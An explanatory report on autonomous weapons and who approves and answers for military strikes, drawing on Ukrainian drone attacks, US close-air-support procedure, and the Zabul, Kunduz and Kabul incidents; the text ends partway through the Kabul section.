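# Human approval and named accountability for strikes by autonomous weapons

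## What an autonomous weapon is, and where people decide in a strike

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had simple ones since the 1980s, mostly for shooting down missiles. In 2026 journalists reported two attacks in the war in Ukraine in which autonomous drones appear to have killed people. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to regulate such weapons.

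Most strikes still need approval from a person with the authority to permit or refuse them. Armed forces often record who that person was, so superiors, investigators and courts know whom to ask for reasons, and whom to discipline or prosecute if the attack was unlawful. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about whether anyone can take responsibility for a strike without knowing what the weapon will hit.

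### The decisions in an ordinary strike

Suppose a commander sends a surveillance drone to watch a road, and its operator notices a truck parked beside a barn. In this finding stage, people have already chosen where to look and which sightings to pass on. An analyst then has to identify the truck, which may be carrying a mortar or hay. The analyst compares the picture with earlier footage and reports from nearby troops, then decides which it is.

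Next, someone with authority uses that answer to permit or refuse the strike. This is the approval, and it usually also settles the weapon and the timing. A pilot, gunner or drone operator then releases the weapon, but normally has a last chance to hold back if, for example, a family has walked out of the barn since the approval. Afterwards someone assesses what the weapon hit, and a commander decides whether to strike again or open an inquiry.

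In practice, the pilot of a small explosive drone at the front may find, identify and attack a vehicle alone within a few minutes, under a superior's standing permission to attack enemy vehicles in that area. So even with a human pilot, the superior can approve a set of strikes without reviewing each one.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, puts three duties on whoever decides on an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty of precautions requires every feasible step to check the target and spare civilians, such as looking again, waiting for a road to empty, choosing a smaller bomb, or calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

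A good photograph may be enough to show that a truck carries a mortar. It can't settle whether a strike would be proportionate, because the expected harm to civilians changes if a bus pulls up nearby, and the military advantage of destroying the truck is greater on the morning of an assault than a week later. The law also judges the approver by what he or she knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. A strike that kills civilians is therefore not automatically a crime, and investigators spend much of their effort establishing what information the approver had.

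### Weapons that select, weapons that home, software that lists

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he gave the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on the deck of a warship, as an example of an autonomous weapon. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can deal with, an operator switches the gun to automatic, and it then aims and fires at them by itself. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and many of these weapons follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. The Turkish broadcaster Anews notes that many drones are not autonomous weapons, since a remote pilot may make every decision about what to attack.

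A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or target groups, that a person has selected. Horowitz's example is a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a lawful target and launches the missile. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects the radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and Horowitz notes that the radar could be on top of a school. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot picked the target. An investigator can later compare what the missile hit with what the pilot meant to hit. After an attack by the ship's gun, an investigator can compare what the gun hit only with a category, incoming missiles, and with the stretch of sea and sky in which the operator switched it on.

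Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Such a program might take in drone footage and satellite images, mark the objects that resemble rocket launchers, and give an officer a list in order of priority. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that current US practice gives AI this kind of supporting role and leaves the final decision to a person. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. AI-assisted systems helped it reach that pace, according to Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, so the figure doesn't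 show how long each approval took, but it explains why some of the worry about human approval concerns software that recommends targets and does not fire weapons.

A small difference can separate an autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one. Horowitz describes a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds something to attack, with software trained on images of Russian tanks. It checks objects until it finds a tank, then dives on it. The soldier who launched it chose the type of target and the area but never saw the tank it destroyed, so the weapon is autonomous. Some Ukrainian attack drones have a pilot until jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, then continue to the target without one. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot had already picked the target. But Horowitz adds that it may also carry a library of permitted targets, and if it can switch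 to a different object in that library after losing its pilot, it becomes autonomous in mid-flight.

Both can have the same airframe, camera and explosive. They differ in their software and the mode in which someone launches them, and an army can change the software in an afternoon. Mako worries that military institutions write their rules for a piece of hardware, and that an update a week later may give it abilities nobody considered when writing those rules.

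### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, selecting and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as the crew can with the ship's gun. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks and nobody can intervene, as with the tank-hunting drone once it is out of contact.

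These labels mark the point at which a person can act, but they don't specify what the person knows when acting, which is most of what matters for the three legal duties. An officer who approves thirty entries an hour from a ranked list, and sees a map coordinate, the word "launcher" and a confidence score for each, is in the loop. A second officer has watched a ridge for three days, knows that the last civilians left on Tuesday, and sends a tank-hunting drone over it for twenty minutes without a radio link. She is out of the loop, but she could answer far more questions about distinction and proportionality than the first officer could.

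Being on the loop can mean just as little. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers three kilometres in nine seconds, and an operator who has that long to overrule a ship's gun will rarely learn anything that would justify doing so. The arrangement is tolerable mostly because the crew already knew that the ship was under attack and that few civilian objects fly towards a warship at that speed.

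The labels are still useful because they distinguish a person who can stop an attack in response to the bus beside the barn from one who has lost contact and can't. Anews notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, where or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, has warned that this difficulty in predicting and limiting the weapon's effects makes the law harder to follow. Watching a ridge for three days partly reduces the difficulty, but the observations become less useful as conditions on the ridge change.

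### Two reported attacks in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces mostly use partial autonomy, with people still central to the decision to attack, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Two reports in the summer of 2026 described greater autonomy, but one had much more evidence to support it than the other.

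The first came out on 10 June, when New Scientist published an account of a test "two years ago", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called Terminator mode. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him on what the operators could follow from then on: "you cannot see the video, nothing". The Ukrainians later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded from the pictures that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck.

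A Ukrainian account, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* ("Autonomous drones without a pilot have destroyed occupiers in Ukraine for the first time"), adds that the drones covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before the autonomous mode took over and that their task was to destroy everything they recognised in a defined stretch of the front. No video of the attack exists.

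The claim is plausible but unproven, since it rests on Kokhanovskyy's word and on an inspection after the fact. The inspection could show that soldiers had died there, but on a front under constant fire it could hardly show which weapon had killed them. Kokhanovskyy's present company had no part in the test, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* ("Ukrainian drones have received a 'Terminator' mode"), and as of August Kyiv had not confirmed that it took place. The date is also uncertain. Mako puts it at about mid-2024, while Главком places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has an interest in showing what they can do. But Ukraine's defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so it would be odd to invent such a test at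 an embassy event.

It is also doubtful that it would be a "first". A United Nations panel reported in March 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without any data link to an operator, though the panel left it unclear whether they had killed anyone, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021). Later writers have sometimes dropped the caveats. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) presents the deaths of at least two combatants near Bakhmut as fact.

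In the second case, nobody disputes that people died. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been fully autonomous. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, summarises the evidence from that investigation in *NYT* (2026). The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Ukrainian experts said they could read the unencrypted memory, which held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of targets the drone was to recognise and attack.

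The evidence varies in strength. The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they fit a drone flying to a fixed point on a map equally well. Terrain images help a drone navigate. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but that doesn't show what the computer was doing. Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the published accounts of it rely on Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side of the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three does not appear in the article. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, nevertheless states as fact that the drone was autonomous, and attributes to experts only the belief that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. It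 is reasonable to infer that the drone was autonomous, and the evidence is much stronger than anything known about Bakhmut, but it does not prove autonomy.

The details also make the case a less clear example than the headlines suggest. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to a specific gas station, and it selected its own target there, apparently propane tanks, only on the final stretch. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching them. Because the operators chose the place and the software chose the object, the drone is close to the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous. The immediate cause of the deaths was a flying error that a remote pilot could also make.

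Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes of Zaporizhzhia that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They also selected a gas station in a city. A gas station is civilian property unless the enemy is using it for military purposes, so their choice raised the question of distinction before the software selected anything. Near Bakhmut, if the account is true, someone released ten drones over a stretch of front and permitted them to destroy whatever they recognised there, although the ministry's rules appear to forbid this. None of the accounts identifies who approved either attack, and it is unclear exactly what that person approved.

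## The commander's initials: approving fire close to friendly troops

In close air support, the US armed forces use a procedure that leaves much less doubt about who approved a strike and what the approval covered. Aircraft on these missions attack enemies so near to friendly troops that the aircrew must coordinate the attack with the troops' movement and fire. When the target is very close, the ground commander accepts the danger to these troops by giving his or her initials, which the pilot receives by radio before the attack.

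This description follows the 25 November 2014 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support*. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in 2019, so the current wording may differ.

### From the request to the release

The supported commander, the ground commander whose troops the strike is meant to help, requests the strike and decides what to attack and what the attack should achieve. The commander may request aircraft in advance or in the middle of a firefight. He or she normally speaks to the aircrew through a qualified controller, who directs the aircraft and clears them to release weapons (in US usage, a joint terminal attack controller). A pilot should treat the controller's word on what the commander wants and has approved as if it came directly from the commander.

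The controller first describes the situation, including where friendly troops are, and then reads out a standard nine-line brief. It tells the pilot where to begin the attack run, the heading and distance to the target, the target's elevation, description and location, how someone will mark it, where the nearest friendly troops are, and which way to leave. The line on friendly troops gives their direction and distance in metres from the target, such as "South 300". A pilot can notice an error in that line only by comparing it with other information, such as a position the controller gave earlier.

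The restrictions on the attack follow the nine lines. They include the commander's initials and "danger close", the warning that friendly troops are near enough to the target to be at risk from the weapon. The pilot must read back every restriction and the target's elevation and location, so that the controller can catch a mistake. NATO doctrine also requires the pilot to read back the line on friendly troops, but US doctrine doesn't.

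The controller and crew then confirm that they mean the same target. As the aircraft begins its final run, the pilot calls "in", and the controller answers "cleared hot", "continue dry" or "abort". Only "cleared hot" permits the pilot to release a weapon. The commander has approved the strike and accepted the risk some minutes before this final clearance. The controller gives it on authority that the commander has delegated for that engagement, and can call off the attack at any point before release. After release it is usually too late, because most weapons in close air support fall for less than 30 seconds. A few guided weapons can steer away from the target in flight, but the Joint Chiefs treat this as a last resort.

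### What one in a thousand measures

An attack is "danger close" if friendly troops are near enough to the target that the weapon has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of incapacitating a soldier. The Joint Chiefs say that the supported commander "must accept responsibility for the risk to friendly forces" in such an attack, and the commander's initials confirm that he or she has done so. The danger-close distance varies with the weapon, and soldiers look it up in a joint firepower handbook. The handbook's usual criterion is based on a soldier lying down in winter clothing and a helmet. It counts him as incapacitated only if he can't function in an assault within five minutes, which leaves out many injuries.

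If ten soldiers lie at this distance, the expected number of casualties is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 per bomb, or one for every hundred bombs. A commander who gives initials accepts a higher risk, because the troops are closer. How much higher depends on the distance given in the line on friendly troops, the ground between them and the target, and how the aircraft delivers the weapon. Walls, trees and slopes can raise or lower the risk considerably.

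The figure also depends on knowing the aim point. Ordinary measurement error is manageable, since a good set of coordinates has a 90 per cent chance of being within 15 metres of the target. It is much worse if the aim point is the friendly troops' own position. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of that mistake, and the bomb would certainly incapacitate anyone at the aim point. The risk to those soldiers is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times the figure in the handbook. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the mistake roughly doubles the risk. The commander's initials cover the risk from a bomb that explodes where expected. Nobody calculates the risk of having the wrong target, although someone may have to make a similar estimate for an autonomous weapon.

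Artillery observers give the same warning but traditionally use a fixed distance. In a US call for fire, the observer says "danger close" if the target is within 600 metres of friendly troops for mortars and field guns. The observer then usually places the first round on the far side of the enemy and moves the fire closer in steps of 100 metres or less. This is slow, but the observer can see where the rounds land before the main fire begins. An aircraft normally drops a 500-pound bomb without a trial shot.

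### What the controller has to see

US doctrine has three types of control, which differ in what the controller must see and in how much one clearance permits.

| Type of control | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The target and the attacking aircraft | One attack |
| Type 2 | The target, directly or through someone else's accurate, real-time information | One attack |
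| Type 3 | The same as for Type 2 | Several attacks, within limits such as an area, a period, a heading or a set of targets |

Under Type 1, the controller watches the aircraft's approach to judge where its weapon will land. This works for an unguided bomb, but a satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates the crew entered, whichever way the aircraft is pointing, so the Joint Chiefs advise against Type 1 for such weapons. Type 2 suits night, bad weather and attacks from high altitude. Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", follows the attacks by radio or video, and can stop them. The Joint Chiefs warn against treating any type as inherently safer than another, since accurate coordinates under Type 2 may protect troops better than a clear view of the aircraft.

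The controller may therefore clear an attack on a target they have never seen with the naked eye. If the information comes from a single remote source, the commander's staff should check it first. The brief separately specifies whether the crew must find the target themselves or can drop the weapon on the coordinates. A crew that misunderstands this will prepare the wrong kind of attack.

If a unit needs air support and has no qualified controller, perhaps because he has been wounded, a sergeant can ask for it directly. The aircrew then take on more of the responsibility because they have to do much of the controller's work. They must get the nine-line brief from someone who may never have given one, find out where every friendly group is, and make sure the ground commander has approved the attack. The commander still decides whether to accept the risk to the troops, but the pilot has no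 second trained person to check the attack.

### One request, from the first call to the initials

Suppose a machine gun in a stone hut has pinned down a platoon. Captain Ruth Okafor commands the company, and her nearest soldiers are 150 metres south of the hut. Her controller can see the hut but not the aircraft, which is above cloud, so he chooses Type 2. The 0.1 per cent distance for the aircraft's only bomb is 200 metres. He asks whether the platoon could move back 50 metres, which would avoid danger close, but the soldiers can't stand up without being shot.

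Okafor asks who else might be in the hut. Her observers have watched it since dawn and have seen only the gun crew enter. She decides that leaving the platoon under fire is worse than the risk from the bomb, approves the strike and gives her initials. The controller reads the nine lines to the pilot, including "South 150". He adds that the aircraft must attack from east to west, so that a bomb falling short or long will miss the platoon. He finishes with "danger close" and Okafor's initials, R.O. The pilot reads back the elevation, the location and the restrictions, and checks that 150 metres agrees with the platoon's last reported position. Two minutes later the pilot calls "in from the east". The controller looks at the hut and the platoon again and says "cleared hot".

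An inquiry could now establish who accepted the risk to the platoon, for which weapon and at what distance. The pilot also had a clear condition for release, and should have asked for the initials if he hadn't received them. But if four soldiers had crawled to within 60 metres of the hut during those two minutes, the risk would no longer have been the one Okafor initialled. If the controller notices such a change, he should abort and ask her again.

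The captain's initials don't excuse the controller or the pilot if they make mistakes. The Joint Chiefs write that "responsibility for the resulting weapons employment remains with the ground commander", but only if the aircrew have passed on all the relevant information and know which target is the correct one. If the pilot had seen soldiers beside the hut and said nothing, he couldn't rely on the captain's acceptance. An urgent report that troops are under fire also doesn't relieve the controller or the crew of the duty to avoid friendly and civilian casualties.

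The initials also do not cover the risk to civilians. A commander can accept a risk for soldiers under her command, but not for a family in the next hut, who have not put themselves under her authority. The Joint Chiefs require a separate judgement, in which the commander or controller applies the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions to the particular target and weapon. Depending on the rules for the operation, a more senior commander may have to decide. Okafor's question about who was in the hut is part of this judgement, and she would have had to ask it even if her own soldiers had been a kilometre away.

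### The B-1B strike of June 2014

On the evening of 9 June 2014 an American B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs on a ridge in Zabul province, Afghanistan, killing five American soldiers and an Afghan sergeant. It was one of the deadliest friendly-fire incidents of the war, according to *Miscommunication blamed for deadly U.S. mistake in Afghanistan* (Burns, 2014). The main evidence is U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), by Major General Jeffrey Harrigian of the Air Force. Central Command blacked out most of the names before releasing it. The soldiers and aircrew were working under the 2009 edition of the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs later changed that edition's definition of danger close, but the report shows that the rule about initials already applied at the time of the strike.

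The ground force had spent the day searching a valley before an election, and helicopters were due to collect it at 21:20. According to CBS News' *Why were five U.S. soldiers killed by an American bomber in Afghanistan?*, Captain Derrick Anderson led the force of 95 American and Afghan soldiers. By evening they were in three groups. Anderson and the controller were together, more than a kilometre from the group that came under fire shortly before 20:00, and the terrain obstructed their view of it.

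Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald was with that group, at the bottom of the valley. He sent five soldiers up the nearby ridge to attack the enemy from higher ground, as Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* recounts. Two of them had radios that didn't work, so McDonald called one back and sent another soldier up to relay messages. The men on the ridge started firing at suspected enemy positions. The bomber's crew saw the rifle flashes and reported them to the controller.

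The controller twice asked whether the bomber's sensor showed any infrared strobes, the flashing lights that friendly soldiers wore. The crew said it showed none, so the controller concluded that the men on the ridge were enemies. But Central Command found that the sensor could not detect these strobes. The pilots' night-vision goggles could, but only up to about 7,000 metres, and the bomber was circling more than 8,000 metres away. At least one man on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet.

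The controller and the crew each thought the other had confirmed the target. The crew relied on the controller's knowledge of where the friendly troops were, while the controller relied on an intermittent video feed from the crew's sensor. Somebody in the ground force heard over the radio that a team had moved uphill, but the information never reached everyone who needed it.

As ground commander, Anderson had the authority to approve the strike, and he approved it in self-defence because he believed enemies on the ridge were shooting at his men. The last known friendly position was about 140 metres south-east of the target, yet Central Command found that nobody declared danger close, so presumably nobody asked Anderson for his initials.

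One reason may be that the people involved had different ideas of when the rule applied. One man told the investigators that danger close meant less than 300 metres, and that this could come down to 100 metres if the troops lay flat or took shelter. Two members of the bomber's crew said the crew had discussed danger close in the cockpit, and they had marked a 140-metre circle around the friendly position on their display. But they never raised danger close with the controller. At 20:01, the controller passed the brief and said the nearest friendly troops were "300 meters west", which was wrong in both distance and direction. This may have ended the crew's concern. Six minutes later they did ask about the friendly position, and were told again that all friendly troops were 300 metres to the west with their strobes on. The earlier position was still on the sensor's screen, and nobody pointed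 out the contradiction.

The error also affected the attack heading. An aircraft flying roughly north-north-west would have passed beside troops west of the ridge. But the group in the valley was actually to the south-east, so the bombs flew over it on their way to the target.

About twenty minutes passed between the brief and the explosion. The crew prepared to drop the bombs on coordinates before realising that the controller wanted them to find the target themselves. They then entered data incorrectly and finally lost radio contact with him, so another aircraft had to relay the words "cleared hot". During this delay McDonald took the strobe off his own helmet, fixed it to a pack in the valley to mark the position as friendly, and climbed the ridge to join the others. Anderson had approved the strike on the ridge before McDonald climbed it. The bombs hit at 20:21, when, according to Central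 Command, it was unclear whether anyone was still firing at the troops.

If the controller had declared danger close at 140 metres, Anderson might have approved the strike with his initials, accepting the risk of fragments hitting the group in the valley, and the bombs would have killed the same six men. But someone would have had to tell him the distance when requesting his initials, and he or his team sergeant might then have checked the map and asked who was on the ridge. The benefit would have come from that conversation rather than from the initials themselves. A controller who believed that the nearest troops were 300 metres away might have seen no reason to start it.

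Central Command found fault with several people. Harrigian accepted that Anderson reasonably believed his troops were under attack and that the rules permitted a strike on that belief. He also found that the commander had focused too much on communicating with headquarters and was less aware of what his own soldiers were doing as a result. The controller had nearly six years' experience but failed to use the standard methods for confirming the target and the friendly positions. It was his first operation with this team, and they had not held a full rehearsal. The crew had not compared the new friendly position with the old one. Harrigian also found it unreasonable to treat the ridge as an enemy position, because the evidence came mainly from one sensor and nobody had compared the location with the last known friendly one. The name is blacked out in this finding, so it is impossible to be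 certain whose judgement he meant.

Press accounts sometimes simplified the division of responsibility. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* attributed the mistake about the bomber's sensor to the controller. All four crew members shared this mistaken belief, as did many ground units and other controllers, and neither the crew's training nor the recommended manuals had corrected it.

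The investigation imposed no punishment and left that decision to senior officers with court-martial authority in each person's chain of command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014). Lieutenant General Charles Cleveland, who led Army Special Operations Command, decided not to relieve the team leader or the team sergeant of their posts, and a spokesman told The Washington Times (2014) that neither would face disciplinary action. Air Force Times' *4 airmen disciplined after June friendly fire incident in Afghanistan* (2015) reported that four airmen received administrative discipline for their part in the strike. Anderson, who had approved the strike, was not among those formally penalized.

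## What putting a name to a strike does

If we call Captain Anderson and the four disciplined airmen all responsible for the six deaths in Zabul, we mean different things by the word. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsible" has several senses. For military strikes, it helps to distinguish five: causing a harm, being in charge, being morally to blame, being answerable and being liable.

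In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts put the enemy close to his patrol, that his snipers reported enemy movement and that his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

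The soldiers who fired caused the injuries most directly, and Ramos contributed by giving permission. He was also in charge, since his job was to permit or refuse the platoon's fire. A platoon leader has that role even when nobody gets hurt.

Blame depends on how well someone acted, given what he knew and could have found out. Ramos had three reports that agreed. If he couldn't check further during the firefight, he made a mistake without doing anything wrong. If a quick radio call would have located the other Rangers, he deserves some blame for not making it.

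A person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it, and Ramos was answerable whether or not he was to blame. A person is liable if they are open to legal punishment, discipline or a duty to compensate. When Ramos said the decision was his, he told his commander whom to ask for reasons and made it harder to blame the snipers for a choice that was not theirs. But he did not settle whether he deserved a penalty. His commander could have accepted his account and then either reprimanded him or sent him back to his platoon.

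### When it is fair to blame the approver

Since Aristotle, philosophers have excused people who acted under compulsion, or in ignorance that was not their own fault. Applied to a strike, and with two additions for the military setting, this gives four conditions under which approval makes a person fairly responsible for the result:

1. The approver has the authority to permit or refuse this strike, and isn't just passing on someone else's decision.
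2. The approver knows enough about what he or she is approving, including who else might be there.
3. The approver has time to think and is free to say no.
4. The strike that follows is the one the approver permitted, and a refusal would have prevented it.

Someone who lacked enough knowledge or time may still be answerable for a strike, because having authority over it is usually enough. Knowledge and time matter for blame, and whether someone had enough of them is easier to judge in particular cases.

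Suppose a shepherd and his son had entered the stone hut before Captain Okafor's observers began watching at dawn, and the bomb killed them along with the gun crew. Okafor had the authority to approve the strike and could have refused, and the strike was carried out as she approved it. Her information was false, but she had asked who was inside and had no reason to distrust the answer. She should have to explain the deaths, but it would be unfair to blame her for them. Perhaps nobody is to blame, since the observers accurately reported what they had seen.

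A colonel who signs thirty strike folders without opening them knows less than Okafor did, yet he is more to blame because he could have read them. If one folder contains a photograph of a playground, not knowing about it doesn't excuse him. He has a better excuse if headquarters gave him twenty minutes for all thirty, which is forty seconds each. Much of the blame then belongs to whoever set that time limit.

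A duty officer may have to enter her name before a missile can launch, even though her general has already ordered the strike and would have another officer do it if she objected. The record should name the general, who made the decision, because her name shows only who was on shift. Pressure is harder to judge than a complete lack of choice. An officer who expects a bad performance review for refusing can still refuse, so fear of the review reduces the blame without removing it.

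Finally, suppose a brigade commander permits her pilots to attack any rocket launcher in a valley for two days. She never sees a target, but she knows the valley and the type of target, and she should know how often pilots mistake a water tanker for a launcher. If they are wrong one time in twenty and she expects forty attacks, she has approved attacks that will hit 40 × 0.05 = 2 wrong vehicles on average. She is responsible for those mistakes even though she didn't know which vehicles would be hit. She isn't to blame in the same way if a pilot deliberately attacks a wedding party, since she never permitted that. If nobody has measured the error rate, she is approving attacks without knowing how often they will hit the wrong vehicle, a little like the colonel with his unopened folders.

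### Naming someone in advance

The usual argument for naming an approver before a strike is that people take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people thought more carefully if they learned before deciding that they would have to justify their choice to someone whose views they didn't know. People who already knew what the audience wanted tended to go along with it, and people who learned of the audience only after committing themselves mostly defended what they had done. An officer whose general wants a thousand targets by morning knows what his audience wants, so putting his name on the file may not make him more careful. There is little direct evidence from real strike approvals.

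A name also creates a record, but the record is useful only if someone connects it to the strike's effects. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a system for managing data on civilian harm that had been on track for first use in October 2025. The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander of the war in Iran said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Without information about civilian harm, a military may know who approved a strike but never learn that there is a reason to investigate it.

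Third, a name gives victims and investigators someone to address, though in practice investigators get most of this benefit. Readers of the redacted Zabul report could usually learn what an officer had done but not who the officer was. Families usually have to deal with the institution rather than a named person.

Naming an approver can also do harm, because someone who must explain every dead civilian, but rarely has to explain a target that got away, has a reason to refuse too often. If Okafor's request had been refused, soldiers in her platoon could have died. The best evidence of such over-caution comes from medicine. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania who faced a high risk of lawsuits, and reported in 2005 that 93 per cent said they sometimes practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. The doctors were describing their own behaviour,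 and they feared lawsuits that a US officer rarely faces, so the figure is a poor guide to how strong the effect is in war.

Putting a name to a strike can also push blame downward. The people who set the pace of a campaign, cut staff or buy the software don't sign individual strikes, so investigators who begin with the signature may never examine their decisions.

### Approving strikes away from friendly troops

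Danger-close initials work partly because the commander who gives them is nearby and her own soldiers bear the risk. When a strike is far from friendly troops, nobody on the ground has asked for it. The approver must hold engagement authority, the power to permit attacks on a given kind of target. The president and the defence secretary hold this authority first and delegate it to a regional commander. It may then pass to a general in an operations centre or someone more junior.

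Many people work on a planned target before the approver sees it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have traditionally taken part, along with commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most of what the approver knows about the target comes from a file summarizing what others learned.

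US planners also estimate how many civilians the strike might harm, using a method with five levels. They start by checking that the target is valid and that no protected site, such as a hospital, is too close. They then look for a weapon, fuse or direction of attack that keeps civilians outside the damaged area. If they can't find one, they estimate casualties from the size of the buildings affected and the number of people likely to be inside at that hour. A strike with a higher estimate needs approval from someone more senior.

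At the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved all of them. Planners may have dropped or redesigned weaker proposals before they reached him.

The method also depends on someone having identified the building correctly. Suppose planners assume ten civilians per 100 square metres for a school during lessons and none for a barracks. If a school with 1,000 square metres of floor is wrongly listed as a barracks, they will estimate zero civilians instead of 100, and nobody will send the decision to a more senior officer, although a hundred children may be inside.

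The Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target, according to current and former national security personnel who spoke to Allam (2026) for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. A lower level makes approval faster, but the named approver may then be a more junior officer with fewer staff to check the file.

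### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The Americans had meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The ground commander who approved the attack couldn't see the hospital, and the crew could see it but mistook it for the other building.

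General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, attributed the attack to human error and failures of communications and equipment, made worse by the stress of combat (Garamone, *Centcom Commander*, 2016). According to Noema, the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew didn't have the list on board. In terms of the four conditions, the approver lacked adequate knowledge, and the crew attacked a building that nobody had meant to approve.

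The US military disciplined 16 people, including one general, over the attack on a hospital in Afghanistan. Associated Press' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016) reported that the penalties were administrative and that nobody faced criminal charges or a court martial. Investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, according to DW's *US military* (2016). But the Pentagon said the attack was not a war crime, because it was unintentional. DW wrote that the letters of reprimand would effectively end the recipients' careers, while the Associated Press said only that such penalties can do so.

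Doctors Without Borders complained of a "lack of meaningful accountability", and the Defense Department rejected calls for an independent inquiry, as RFE/RL reported. The charity had good reason to want outsiders to check the military's findings. But the military's own inquiry did lead to changes. By Noema's account, the military gave 9,000 personnel more training on the rules of engagement, moved to load the no-strike list onto aircraft computers in advance and gave the charity better ways to reach US forces. These changes, which didn't depend on a prosecution, addressed some of the failures at Kunduz.

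### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, a US drone fired a missile at a white car in the city. The team had followed the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

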